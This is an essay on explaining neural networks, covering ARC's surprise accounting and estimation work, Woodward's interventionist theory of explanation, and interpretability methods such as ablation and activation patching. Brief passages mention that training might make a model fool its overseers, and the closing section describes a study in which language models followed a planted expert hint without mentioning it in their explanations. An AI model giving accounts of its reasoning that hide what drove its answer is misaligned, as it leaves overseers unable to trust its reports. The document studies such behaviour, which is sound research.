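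Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, applies the same rule to every part of a network in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). If two hidden units rise and fall together on 100 samples, we still may not assume that they do so on other inputs, but we may choose at random what to check. For example, to compare how many whole numbers up to 2^30 have an even or an odd number of prime factors, we can score each number +1 for even or −1 for odd and estimate the average score. A sampling estimate adds up the scores of m randomly chosen numbers and divides by m. A mechanistic estimate uses the default assumption that each score is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and is unrelated to the others. The unchecked scores then have an expected sum of zero, so the mechanistic estimate divides the same sum by 2^30. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so for now readers have to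 rely largely on examples like this one to understand the term.

### Surprise accounting

A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses between ten answers, we might estimate its accuracy at 10% before analysing anything. ARC therefore measures the quality of an explanation with a method it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

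Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts how many things in the explanation worked out by chance. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we have the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they are both measured in bits, so we can add them.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The same eight inputs feed both halves of the circuit. Each half uses seven AND or OR gates to reduce the eight values to four, then two, then one, and a final gate combines the two results. NOT gates are scattered throughout. The circuit looks random, yet it seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are.

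Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, because there are 2^8 = 256 possible inputs and the output could have been either value on each.

We might first notice that the final gate is an OR gate. Specifying this takes one bit, since it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE output now has only about 0.415 bits of surprise.

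The NOT gates also follow a pattern. We can pair each gate input in the top half with the corresponding one in the bottom half, and pair the two inputs of the final gate with each other. In the eight pairs nearest the circuit's inputs, exactly one member has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both members have one or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits. It means the two halves tend to give opposite outputs. Their first signals are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. The correlation halves at each layer, because we have not yet noticed any pattern in the AND and OR gates, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. That gate is an OR gate, which outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, so the negative correlation raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The observation saves barely more than the 15 bits it takes.

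Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This adds seven bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating combinations of ANDs and ORs, this pattern and the pattern of NOT gates together make the bottom half the negation of the top half. One of the halves must therefore be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
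|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and attaching a negated copy, so it knows there is almost certainly nothing more to find. More generally, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Of the last three explanations in the table, only the final one is a proof, but surprise accounting also counts what the other two explain. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

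Surprise accounting fixes one fault of the DN model by counting irrelevant premises against an explanation. If we explain an output of network A partly by saying that a is odd, the premise adds one bit and makes the output no less surprising, so the total goes up. Surprise accounting doesn't solve the flagpole problem, because the total doesn't depend on the direction of causation. The total does depend on what we think the alternatives were. For example, noticing the OR gate adds one bit only if an AND gate was equally likely.

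### Three networks from AlgZoo

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent, so they read one number at a time and update the same hidden units after each. ARC wants to explain why they are accurate when the numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

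The smallest reads two numbers, x0 and x1, and has 10 parameters. With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 times. ARC explained its accuracy as follows:

1. Rescale the hidden units so that the weights on the input are exactly 1 and −1. The rescaled network is equivalent to the original, so this costs nothing.
2. Check the signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger than 1 in size. This costs 14 bits. It implies that the difference between the network's two output scores is always a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are positive and take different values in six regions of the input space.
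3. Check which of a0 and a1 is larger in four of the regions. This costs 4 bits and shows that the network is always right there.
4. Check that a0 and a1 are equal to within about one part in 2^11 in the other two regions. This costs about 22 bits and shows that the network can go wrong there only when x0 and x1 are almost equal.

The analysis gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, using a handful of calculations where sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the network, and therefore regards the network as fully understood. The analysis also led ARC to a hand-built version whose weights are all 1 or −1. This version scores the first position by x1 − x0 and the second by x0 − x1, so it is always right.

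Checking regions one by one does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the computation. The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure of that than it is for the first.

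The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units do, using the same identity that makes network A work. One approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others track the largest number with a different position left out. This helps with the task because when the largest number is left out, the second-largest becomes the maximum. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate, although it needs 22 hidden units.

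ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it does not yield an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, though many interpretability researchers would probably count it as good progress. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that ARC has not untangled, and ARC has not accounted for the errors in its approximations. It would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, and has challenged other researchers to do it. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director later in 2026, wrote in the discussion of his *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone. One commenter claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, but readers could not check the claim because the code was private.

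### The matching sampling principle

For practical purposes, ARC mostly compares an estimate's error with the error that sampling would give for the same amount of computation. The matching sampling principle is its conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well. In the version that ARC endorses, a network with weights θ takes a random input x and a second input c, the context, which selects one of many questions about the network. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than θ itself, such that G meets these requirements for any tolerance ε:

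1. Up to a constant factor, it takes no longer than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its average squared error over random contexts is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output, which is the error we would expect from averaging 1/ε² samples.
3. It is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.1, for example, G has to match the accuracy of a hundred samples in about the time it takes to run the network a hundred times. The context prevents π from just stating the answer. ARC does not require π to be understandable to any person. The third requirement has no formal definition, so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

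ARC believes this because a discrepancy too large to be chance must come from some structure. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that sampling could detect with about 10,000 runs. Perhaps different gates reuse the same inputs, so their results are correlated. Then π can describe the correlations, and G can correct its estimate without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only needs to specify which bits matter, and G can check the combinations itself.

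In the second case, G does only slightly better than sampling if it has time to check just half the combinations. ARC therefore claims only to match sampling in general, though it expects to do much better when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe's probability is 10^−18, so sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately, using about three million runs in total.

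### Wide networks with random weights

In May 2026 ARC published its most substantial result so far, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate affine maps with a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The weights were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, as they would be before training, and the inputs were Gaussian too. The task was to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights, without running it on any input.

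Their method, cumulant propagation, works out how the weights transform the whole distribution of inputs, layer by layer. In Network A, for example, let a and b be independent standard Gaussian variables, so that a − b is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of ReLU(a − b) is then 1/√π, or about 0.56. Since b averages zero, the average output is also about 0.56. An average of 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.08.

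Network A allows an exact answer because it has only one hidden unit. In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers are no longer Gaussian, because ReLU has set negative values to zero. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The method tracks cumulants up to some order K and ignores almost all the rest. A larger K takes more computation but reduces the error if the network is wide enough.

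The theorem concerns networks with a fixed number of layers and n units in each. Sampling achieves an average squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², and Wu and colleagues prove that their basic method does the same. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a more efficient version takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster than sampling. The proof covers only polynomial functions between the layers, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to it.

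Their experiments did use ReLU. They compared the estimates with averages over 2^34 (about 17 billion) samples. In networks 256 units wide, the more efficient versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4, though the theory implies they would beat it again in a wider network. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

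The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a unit's value exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events rarer than one in 5,695, drawing that many samples gives a worse estimate than guessing that the event never happens. The mechanistic estimate was still within about 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

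This is strong evidence that deduction can beat sampling, but the networks were untrained. The result supports ARC's default assumption where it is most likely to hold, and does not test whether an estimator can take account of structure that training produces. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each step of training. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and the present method would ignore them. ARC suspects that an explanation could be used to identify which ones to track, but has not yet shown how.

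Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the small network is partly trained. Very deep networks and narrow ones remain open problems even when their weights are random.

### Can anyone find the explanations?

ARC recommends a series of posts by David Matolcsi, one of its former researchers, to readers interested in the objections to its plans. One serious worry is that good explanations might exist but be too hard to find. ARC raised this early on in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, where it called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk because it had no simple intuitive reason to think this step was tractable.

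One of ARC's replies is that if finding explanations is intractable, interpretability faces an important obstacle. This reply is only partly convincing, because ARC asks more of an explanation than most interpretability researchers do. For example, its account of five units in the 432-parameter network might be useful even though it does not give an estimate of the accuracy.

Christiano separates two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind. The second is that explaining a phenomenon takes little more effort than discovering it. Mathematicians working without computers have discovered thousands of striking patterns, and they have generally managed to explain them without computers too. Gradient descent, the step-by-step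 adjustment that trains networks, now finds far more complicated behaviour, so he hopes it can also find the explanations. He gives the second bet less than a 50% chance of succeeding, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The historical record may make the second bet look better than it is, since mathematicians often choose problems because they seem tractable.

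Cryptography gives a more specific reason for doubt. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs. Winer argues that if someone could scramble a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to watch the training and record structure as it forms. One version of the matching sampling principle therefore pairs every training algorithm with an explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run. Winer concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem that requires identifying and using structure, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

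### Networks trained on real data

A method that worked on every AlgZoo network might still not work on a language model, because a formula describes the AlgZoo input distribution exactly, while a language model's inputs come from people and documents. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" does well partly because people write that, and nobody can deduce what people write from the model's weights alone.

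Winer accepts that we can only learn by measurement how often people ask a model for homework help or relationship advice. He proposes to learn about the data from samples but to reason about the model mechanistically. His reason is that training has optimised the model to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised the natural world this way. In a simple case, the inputs might be Gaussian with a known variance but an unknown mean. We could estimate the mean from samples and then deduce the model's average output, which would be more accurate than running the same samples through the model.

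Separating the data from the model in this way is much harder when the data is text, because a language model's weights contain a great deal of information about the text it learned from. Christiano includes this separation among the ambitious goals to which he gives a 10% chance. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real data, although he thinks the problem has recently become a series of bounded technical questions.

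## The case for covariation in the philosophy of science

James Woodward developed the best-known case for covariation in stages. He began in 1979 with a small amendment to Hempel, a condition he called functional interdependence. The law in an explanation must contain variables, and changing their values must let us derive other explananda. The law about men and birth control pills fails this test because no value for the pills lets us derive that a man becomes pregnant.

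Woodward's later work departs much further from Hempel. It drops the requirement of a law and treats what-if information as the essence of explanation.

### The charged wire

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, begins with a textbook derivation that Hempel would have accepted. A long straight wire carries a positive charge spread evenly along it, and we want to explain the strength of the electric field around it. Coulomb's law gives the field of a single small charge, which weakens with the square of the distance. The derivation divides the wire into short segments, each with charge dq, and each segment contributes

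dE = (1/4πε₀)(dq/s²)

where s is the distance from the segment to the point of interest and ε₀ is a physical constant. The parts of these contributions that run parallel to the wire cancel, because every segment on one side has a matching segment on the other. Adding up the rest gives

E = λ/(2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per metre and r is the perpendicular distance from the wire.

The argument meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, with Coulomb's law as the general law. If λ is a billionth of a coulomb per metre, the field one metre away should be about 18 volts per metre.

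Woodward accepts all this but thinks the explanation works because the formula shows how the field would change if the conditions changed. The field halves when the distance doubles, and it doubles when the charge doubles. Coulomb's law also gives the field for other shapes. Outside a charged sphere, for example, doubling the distance from the centre cuts the field to a quarter. The derivation also shows that the field doesn't depend on whether the wire is copper or iron, or on who made it.

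The formula shows this because it keeps λ and r as variables. Someone who put the numbers in at the start would also get 18 volts per metre. They would have equally good grounds for expecting that value, but would not learn that the field depends on the distance and not on the metal.

Woodward claims that answering a range of what-if questions is "not just necessary but also sufficient" for a successful explanation. To support this, he needs cases that have either a deduction from a law or answers to what-if questions, but not both. The wire example is not enough by itself because it has both, and either might be what makes it an explanation. The birth control pills example has a deduction from a law but no answers to what-if questions. For the opposite case, Woodward turns to sciences that have few laws.

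### What counts as an intervention

What-if questions can be ambiguous. A fall in atmospheric pressure makes a barometer drop and also brings on a storm, but the barometer does not explain the storm. Yet in one sense, there would have been no storm if the barometer had stayed steady, because that would have meant the pressure was steady too. Woodward removes the ambiguity by counting only what-if questions in which an intervention brings about the change.

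Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, introduces his conditions with a drug trial. Let X be whether a patient receives the drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and I the process by which the experimenters give or withhold the drug. I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets these conditions:

1. I changes the value of X, and the change is entirely due to I.
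2. According to the generalisation under test, this change in X should change Y.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X.
4. I is not correlated with other causes of Y, except those that lie on the route from I through X to Y.

A placebo effect breaks condition 3, because patients who know they are in the treatment group may recover partly because of hope. Putting healthier patients in the treatment group breaks condition 4. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, treatment is correlated with the bacterium's death, which is itself a cause of recovery. The exception in condition 4 allows this, because the bacterium's death is how the drug works.

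To test whether a barometer's reading affects storms, we could set the dial to a high or low reading chosen by a random number generator and nail it in place. The dial would no longer respond to the pressure, and whether a storm occurred would not depend on where we had nailed it. Changing the reading by changing the pressure would not count as an intervention, because the pressure affects the storm other than through the reading.

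A natural process can count as an intervention if it meets the conditions, even if no person is involved. Woodward even allows interventions that are physically impossible. But the same individual must be able to have either value of X. He doubts that we have any coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout, and if we don't, there can be no intervention on an animal's species.

In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, an intervention on a variable removes the arrows into it and keeps the arrows out of it. Setting h to 2 in network A is an intervention on h because it overrides the equation for h, leaves the equation y = h + b unchanged, and affects y only through h.

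### Invariance instead of laws

A generalisation is invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions on the variables in it. One of Woodward's examples is an equation for the height Y of a plant:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ is the amount of fertiliser and U stands for everything else. If one more unit of water would make the plant taller by about a₁, the equation helps to explain the plant's height. Nobody would call it a law of nature, and it fails if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C. But Coulomb's law also breaks down at distances so small that quantum effects matter. Woodward regards the difference between the plant equation and Coulomb's law as one of degree.

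This does not make every true generalisation explanatory. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true when the weather changes, but it would be invariant only if a penny put in the pocket turned into a dime.

A network's equations easily pass this test. On Woodward's account, they only have to keep holding when someone changes the inputs or the activations, and they do so by construction. It doesn't matter that they are not laws of nature.

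Invariance also distinguishes between models that fit the same observations. Woodward discusses two systems of equations of the kind that economists use. In a simplified version, the first system is

X₃ = X₁ + U

X₄ = X₂ + 2X₃ + V

where U and V are unmeasured influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₄ = 2X₁ + X₂ + (2U + V), which does not contain X₃. The second system keeps the equation for X₃ but uses this new equation for X₄. The two systems imply exactly the same statistics for the four measured variables, so observation alone cannot tell us which is right. An intervention can. If the first system describes the causal structure, raising X₃ by 1 from outside raises X₄ by 2. If the second does, X₄ stays where it was.

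Woodward adds that in the correct model we should be able to change each coefficient separately, as we can change one part of a machine and leave the others alone. An equation can therefore fit the data well without being explanatory. Similarly, in network A, the formulas y = ReLU(a − b) + b and y = max(a, b) agree on every input, but only the first lets us work out what happens when we set the hidden unit to 2.

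### Explanatory depth

Invariance comes in degrees, and Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use this to account for why some explanations are deeper than others. They give an explanation this form:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Therefore Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

This is still a deduction, so Woodward's dispute with Hempel is mainly about what makes a deduction explanatory. Instead of a law, Hitchcock and Woodward require a generalisation g that is invariant under at least some "testing interventions", interventions that should change Y according to g. For network A at (3, 5), raising a to 7 is a testing intervention, but raising a to 4 is not, because the formula predicts no change in the output.

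Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², relates the height of a drop in metres to its duration in seconds. An object dropped from 19.6 metres lands after two seconds. The law gives the right answer if we change the height moderately. It fails for a height that is large compared with the earth's radius, and it fails on Mars. For short drops, Newton's laws imply

h = (GM/2R²)t²

where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the planet's mass and radius. We can now work out that the same drop takes just over three seconds on Mars. Galileo's law treats the planet as a fixed background, while Newton's laws make its mass and radius variables. Hitchcock and Woodward think this is perhaps the most fundamental way of making an explanation deeper.

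A generalisation can also improve by becoming more accurate, by holding over a wider range of values, or by depending less on how someone sets those values. The plant equation uses the total amount of water, so it gives the wrong height if a gardener gives the plant the whole season's water on the last day. An equation with a separate variable for each week would predict the height better. These improvements can conflict. A simple equation fitted to measurements of plants may predict height more accurately than a theory of plant growth that covers many more what-if questions.

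The range of values must also include those close to the actual ones. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a distorted version of Galileo's law that gives the right answer at a few chosen heights and the wrong answer in between. They compare it to a broken watch that shows the right time twice a day, and conclude that it explains nothing.

The depth of an explanation does not depend on how many different systems its generalisation covers. If we combine Galileo's law with the gas laws, the result covers both falling objects and gases, but it explains a three-second fall no better than Galileo's law alone. Hitchcock and Woodward also compare a biological neural circuit found in both snails and people with one found in a single species of snail. If the generalisations about the two circuits are equally invariant, they explain equally well. By the same reasoning, finding one mechanism in many artificial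 networks does not by itself deepen the explanation of any of them. Hempel's account does not obviously allow for differences in depth, since a narrow law gives us as much reason to expect an event as a broad one does.

A generalisation explains only if it is invariant under at least one testing intervention. The claim about the birth control pills doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the attempt to explain a flagpole's height by its shadow, because shining a lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole. Explanations that meet the condition can differ in depth.

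Hitchcock and Woodward argue that Philip Kitcher's rival theory cannot both separate explanations from non-explanations and allow some explanations to be deeper than others. Kitcher holds that science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. He denies that taking birth control pills explains why Jones, a man, does not become pregnant, because explaining this by Jones's sex belongs to a more unified set of explanations. But Newton's laws unify more than Galileo's law does, so the same rule would imply that Galileo's law explains nothing.

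One objection to linking depth with what-if questions is that the most detailed account would always be the best, because a more detailed account generally answers more such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* attributes this objection to Brad Weslake and to Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (2016). If the objection is right, the link implies that the deepest explanation of a network is the full set of its equations, which most people who ask for an explanation find unhelpful.

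### Circularity and overdetermination

Woodward's definition of an intervention relies on causal notions at nearly every step, so we can't use it to define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but denies that the definition is viciously circular, because its conditions concern the causes of X and the other causes of Y and don't require us to know whether X causes Y. People running a drug trial, for example, have to know how they assigned patients to groups, but not whether the drug works. We can still test one causal claim only by assuming others. This is a minor limitation for a neural network, because the equations show every route by which one quantity affects another.

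Overdetermined events are harder for the account. Suppose Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Billy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Billy had not thrown, Suzy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. So whether the bottle shatters does not depend on Billy's throw, even though his throw explains why it shattered.

Woodward set such cases aside by considering only general explananda, such as regularities and averages. He believed he could extend the account to single events but did not do so in these papers. The restriction matters more for networks, because people often want to know why a network gave a particular output. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever at least one of two hidden units is active, and on some input both are. Switching off either unit leaves the output at 1, so someone who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Switching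 off both corrects the mistake. The same test does not fully resolve the case of the rocks, since preventing both throws would save the bottle but would not show whose rock broke it.

### Explanations that are not causal

The philosopher Marc Lange argues that a law can explain a regularity without causing it, since laws cannot be causes. Coulomb's law explains why every pair of charged bodies in the history of the universe has exerted the force that the law requires. It does so by showing that the regularity would have held even if the bodies had existed under other conditions.

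Hitchcock and Woodward consider the stability of planetary orbits, which seems to depend mathematically on the number of dimensions of space-time. This dependence answers a what-if question, but it is implausible to think of anyone intervening on the number of dimensions. They suggest that all explanations answer what-if questions, and that an explanation is causal when the questions concern interventions. This broader account covers the orbits, but it does not easily cover Lange's example, where the explanation consists in showing that the regularity would have been the same. It might cover that example if we may also ask what would have happened under a different law.

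We can ask both mathematical and causal questions about a neural network. As a function, the network is a mathematical object, and nobody can intervene on a mathematical fact. But an engineer can change the physical states of a computer that runs the network, so we can ask causal questions too. As long as the computer works correctly, both kinds of question have the same answers. Woodward's account can therefore apply to networks even if it covers only causal explanation.

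### Strevens's rival account

Michael Strevens offers a more direct challenge, because he repairs the derivation account without using what-if questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "kairetic" account starts with a deduction that follows the causal influences leading to an event. We then remove every premise the deduction doesn't need, and weaken the others as far as we can while the event still follows. The remaining premises state the facts that made a difference to the event. To explain why a window shattered, we might keep the fact that a rock hit it hard enough to break it and discard the rock's exact speed.

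This procedure handles both standard problem cases. It removes the pills, because we can deduce without mentioning them that Jones does not become pregnant. It also excludes the deduction of the pole's height from its shadow, because that deduction runs from effect to cause.

For network A at (3, 5), the procedure weakens "a is 3" to "a is at most 5", which removes the irrelevant detail from the original trace, and y = 5 still follows. The pills and the flagpole therefore do not by themselves favour covariation over derivation, since someone who prefers derivation can add a rule about causal direction and a rule for removing irrelevant premises.

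The shortened derivation still leaves out the fact that the output rises to 7 if a rises to 7. Strevens doesn't think an explanation of y = 5 has to include this, but Woodward thinks we explain the output partly by showing what it would be under other conditions.

On its own, Strevens's procedure would let us group very different causes together. Rocks and sonic booms can both shatter windows, so we could weaken the premise to "a rock or a sonic boom struck the window", and the shattering would still follow. Strevens rules this out by requiring that the grouped causes be similar at the level of fundamental physics. Critics find this requirement vague. Angela Potochnik points out that ecologists use the same equations for many different pairs of predator and prey, and seem untroubled by the physical differences between them.

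### First applications to neural networks

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (2020), Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten applied Woodward's account to a dispute about attention. Many researchers had treated the weights that an attention layer gives to different words as an explanation of the network's output. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this by scrambling the attention weights of trained networks and searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output unchanged. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set attention weights to zero and found that the output often stayed the same, sometimes even with more than 90% of them removed.

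Grimsley and colleagues argue that these manipulations were not surgical, because the attention layer depends on the network's earlier layers and the experimenters did not hold all the relevant variables constant. They conclude that attention weights cannot provide causal explanations, and recommend that researchers look to non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones.

This conclusion seems to require more than Woodward's conditions do. The earlier layers normally determine the attention weights, but an intervention is supposed to cut a variable off from its usual causes, as nailing the dial cuts the barometer off from the pressure. Grimsley and colleagues also hold that we cannot intervene surgically on a variable that affects the output only through other variables, because we cannot hold them constant and still change the output, but Woodward's conditions explicitly allow an effect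 to travel through intermediate variables.

Overwriting the attention weights for one input, while letting the rest of the calculation run as usual, therefore appears to be an intervention on them. If the output does not change, that is a causal finding that the output does not depend on those weights over the range tested, although the network may also contain redundancy like that in the example with two hidden units.

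Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter had a different concern, that changing one layer while keeping the others fixed may be misleading because training had adjusted the earlier layers and the attention layer together. When they required the whole network to be consistent with the altered weights, they could change the weights much less without changing the output. This is a good reason to interpret the interventions cautiously, but it does not show that causal explanation is impossible.

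Woodward's account also applies to the explanations that automated systems give to users. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the system would have approved the loan if their income had been a certain amount higher. This answers a single what-if question, but Woodward requires a generalisation that covers both the actual case and the alternative. Applicants can guess the rule that connects income to approval, but they may guess wrongly. A heatmap of the pixels that most affect an image classifier is similarly incomplete, because it doesn't show how the output depends on those pixels.

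Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples in an experiment where a system advised on insulin doses. Participants who saw two example cases for each decision were no better at identifying the relevant factor, or at predicting the system's advice, than participants who received no explanation. Those who saw a rule, such as one stating how much alcohol would have changed the advice, were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice. The experimenters suspected that their rules were too narrow, because each applied to a single decision. The results fit the view that a generalisation explains more than isolated cases, and that a narrow one explains little. But the experiment measured what people learned from the explanations, which also depends on how easy the explanations were to follow.

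One explanation of a classifier can be deeper than another, as Newton's laws are deeper than Galileo's. Wieland Brendel described a classifier that responds to fingers when it identifies a tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for photographs. A heatmap can show this for one photograph. A deeper explanation would treat the training data as a variable and show how the classifier would have differed if more of the photographs had shown tench that nobody was holding.

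## How covariation with internal variables is shown in a network

A heatmap and a message about a rejected loan both describe how an output depends on the inputs. LIME, a popular method from 2016, does this more systematically by fitting a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the network's outputs on inputs close to the one we are asking about. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats giving a network an input as an intervention, so it counts a good fit as a causal finding. But LIME doesn't use anything the network computes between input and output, so it gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike.

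Two such networks can still work differently. Geiger and colleagues describe one that finds the larger of two positive numbers with three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

h₃ = ReLU(a + b)

y = ½(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

For the input (3, 5), the three units have values 0, 2 and 8, and the output is half their sum, 5. This network gives the same output as network A on every positive input, and both have a unit that computes ReLU(a − b). But if we set that unit to 2 for the input (3, 5), the output becomes 7 in network A and 6 in the three-unit network.

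Someone who only wants to know how the output depends on a and b can ignore this difference. It is harder to ignore in a language model, because nobody can test more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal might depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something superficial, such as the mention of a demographic group. Either could produce the same refusals on the requests we tested, but refusals that depend on the toxicity representation are much more likely to generalise to new requests.

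A network can contain information that its output doesn't depend on. In the late 2010s, many researchers trained classifiers called probes to predict some property of a text, such as its grammatical structure, from a language model's activations. Mueller and colleagues note that these studies often did not check their claims causally. Suppose we add a unit k = ReLU(a) to network A but give it a weight of zero in the output. A probe could read any positive a perfectly from k, but changing k would not change the output.

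### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether the network uses an internal variable, we have to change it. Mueller and colleagues express the result as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is some measure of the output, z is the internal variable, z₁ is its normal value on x, and z₂ is the value we replace it with. The word "do" marks an intervention.

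In network A, ablating the hidden unit h by setting it to zero lowers the output from 7 to 4 on the input (7, 4). On (3, 5) the same ablation has no effect, because h is already zero. Replacing h with its average instead can give a different result. If a and b are uniform between 0 and 1, the average is 1/6. On the input (0.3, 0.5), setting h to 1/6 changes the output from 0.5 to about 0.67, while setting it to zero changes nothing. The result of an ablation therefore depends on the replacement value.

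Researchers use ablation to find circuits, the small parts of a network that account for its behaviour on one task. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a circuit is faithful if ablating every connection outside it doesn't change that behaviour. Most earlier studies tested connections one at a time, which takes too long in a large model, so some researchers use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, though less accurately. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark covering four tasks and five models, compares methods for finding circuits and, separately, methods for finding where a network stores a particular variable.

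In activation patching, the replacement value comes from another input. Suppose two units are both active on a first input, where the output is 1, and both inactive on a second, where it is 0. "Noising" runs the network on the first input and patches in a value from the second. "Denoising" does the reverse. If the output is 1 whenever at least one unit is active, noising one unit has no effect, but denoising one unit restores the output to 1. If the output is 1 only when both units are active, noising one unit changes the output to 0, but denoising one unit leaves it at 0. If the output is the sum of the two units' contributions, both tests show an effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two tests to tell these cases apart, with little extra computation.

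Even a clear effect may not show what a variable represents. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The sentence made three models give that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models explained their answers, they rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the information about which answer the expert was said to have chosen.

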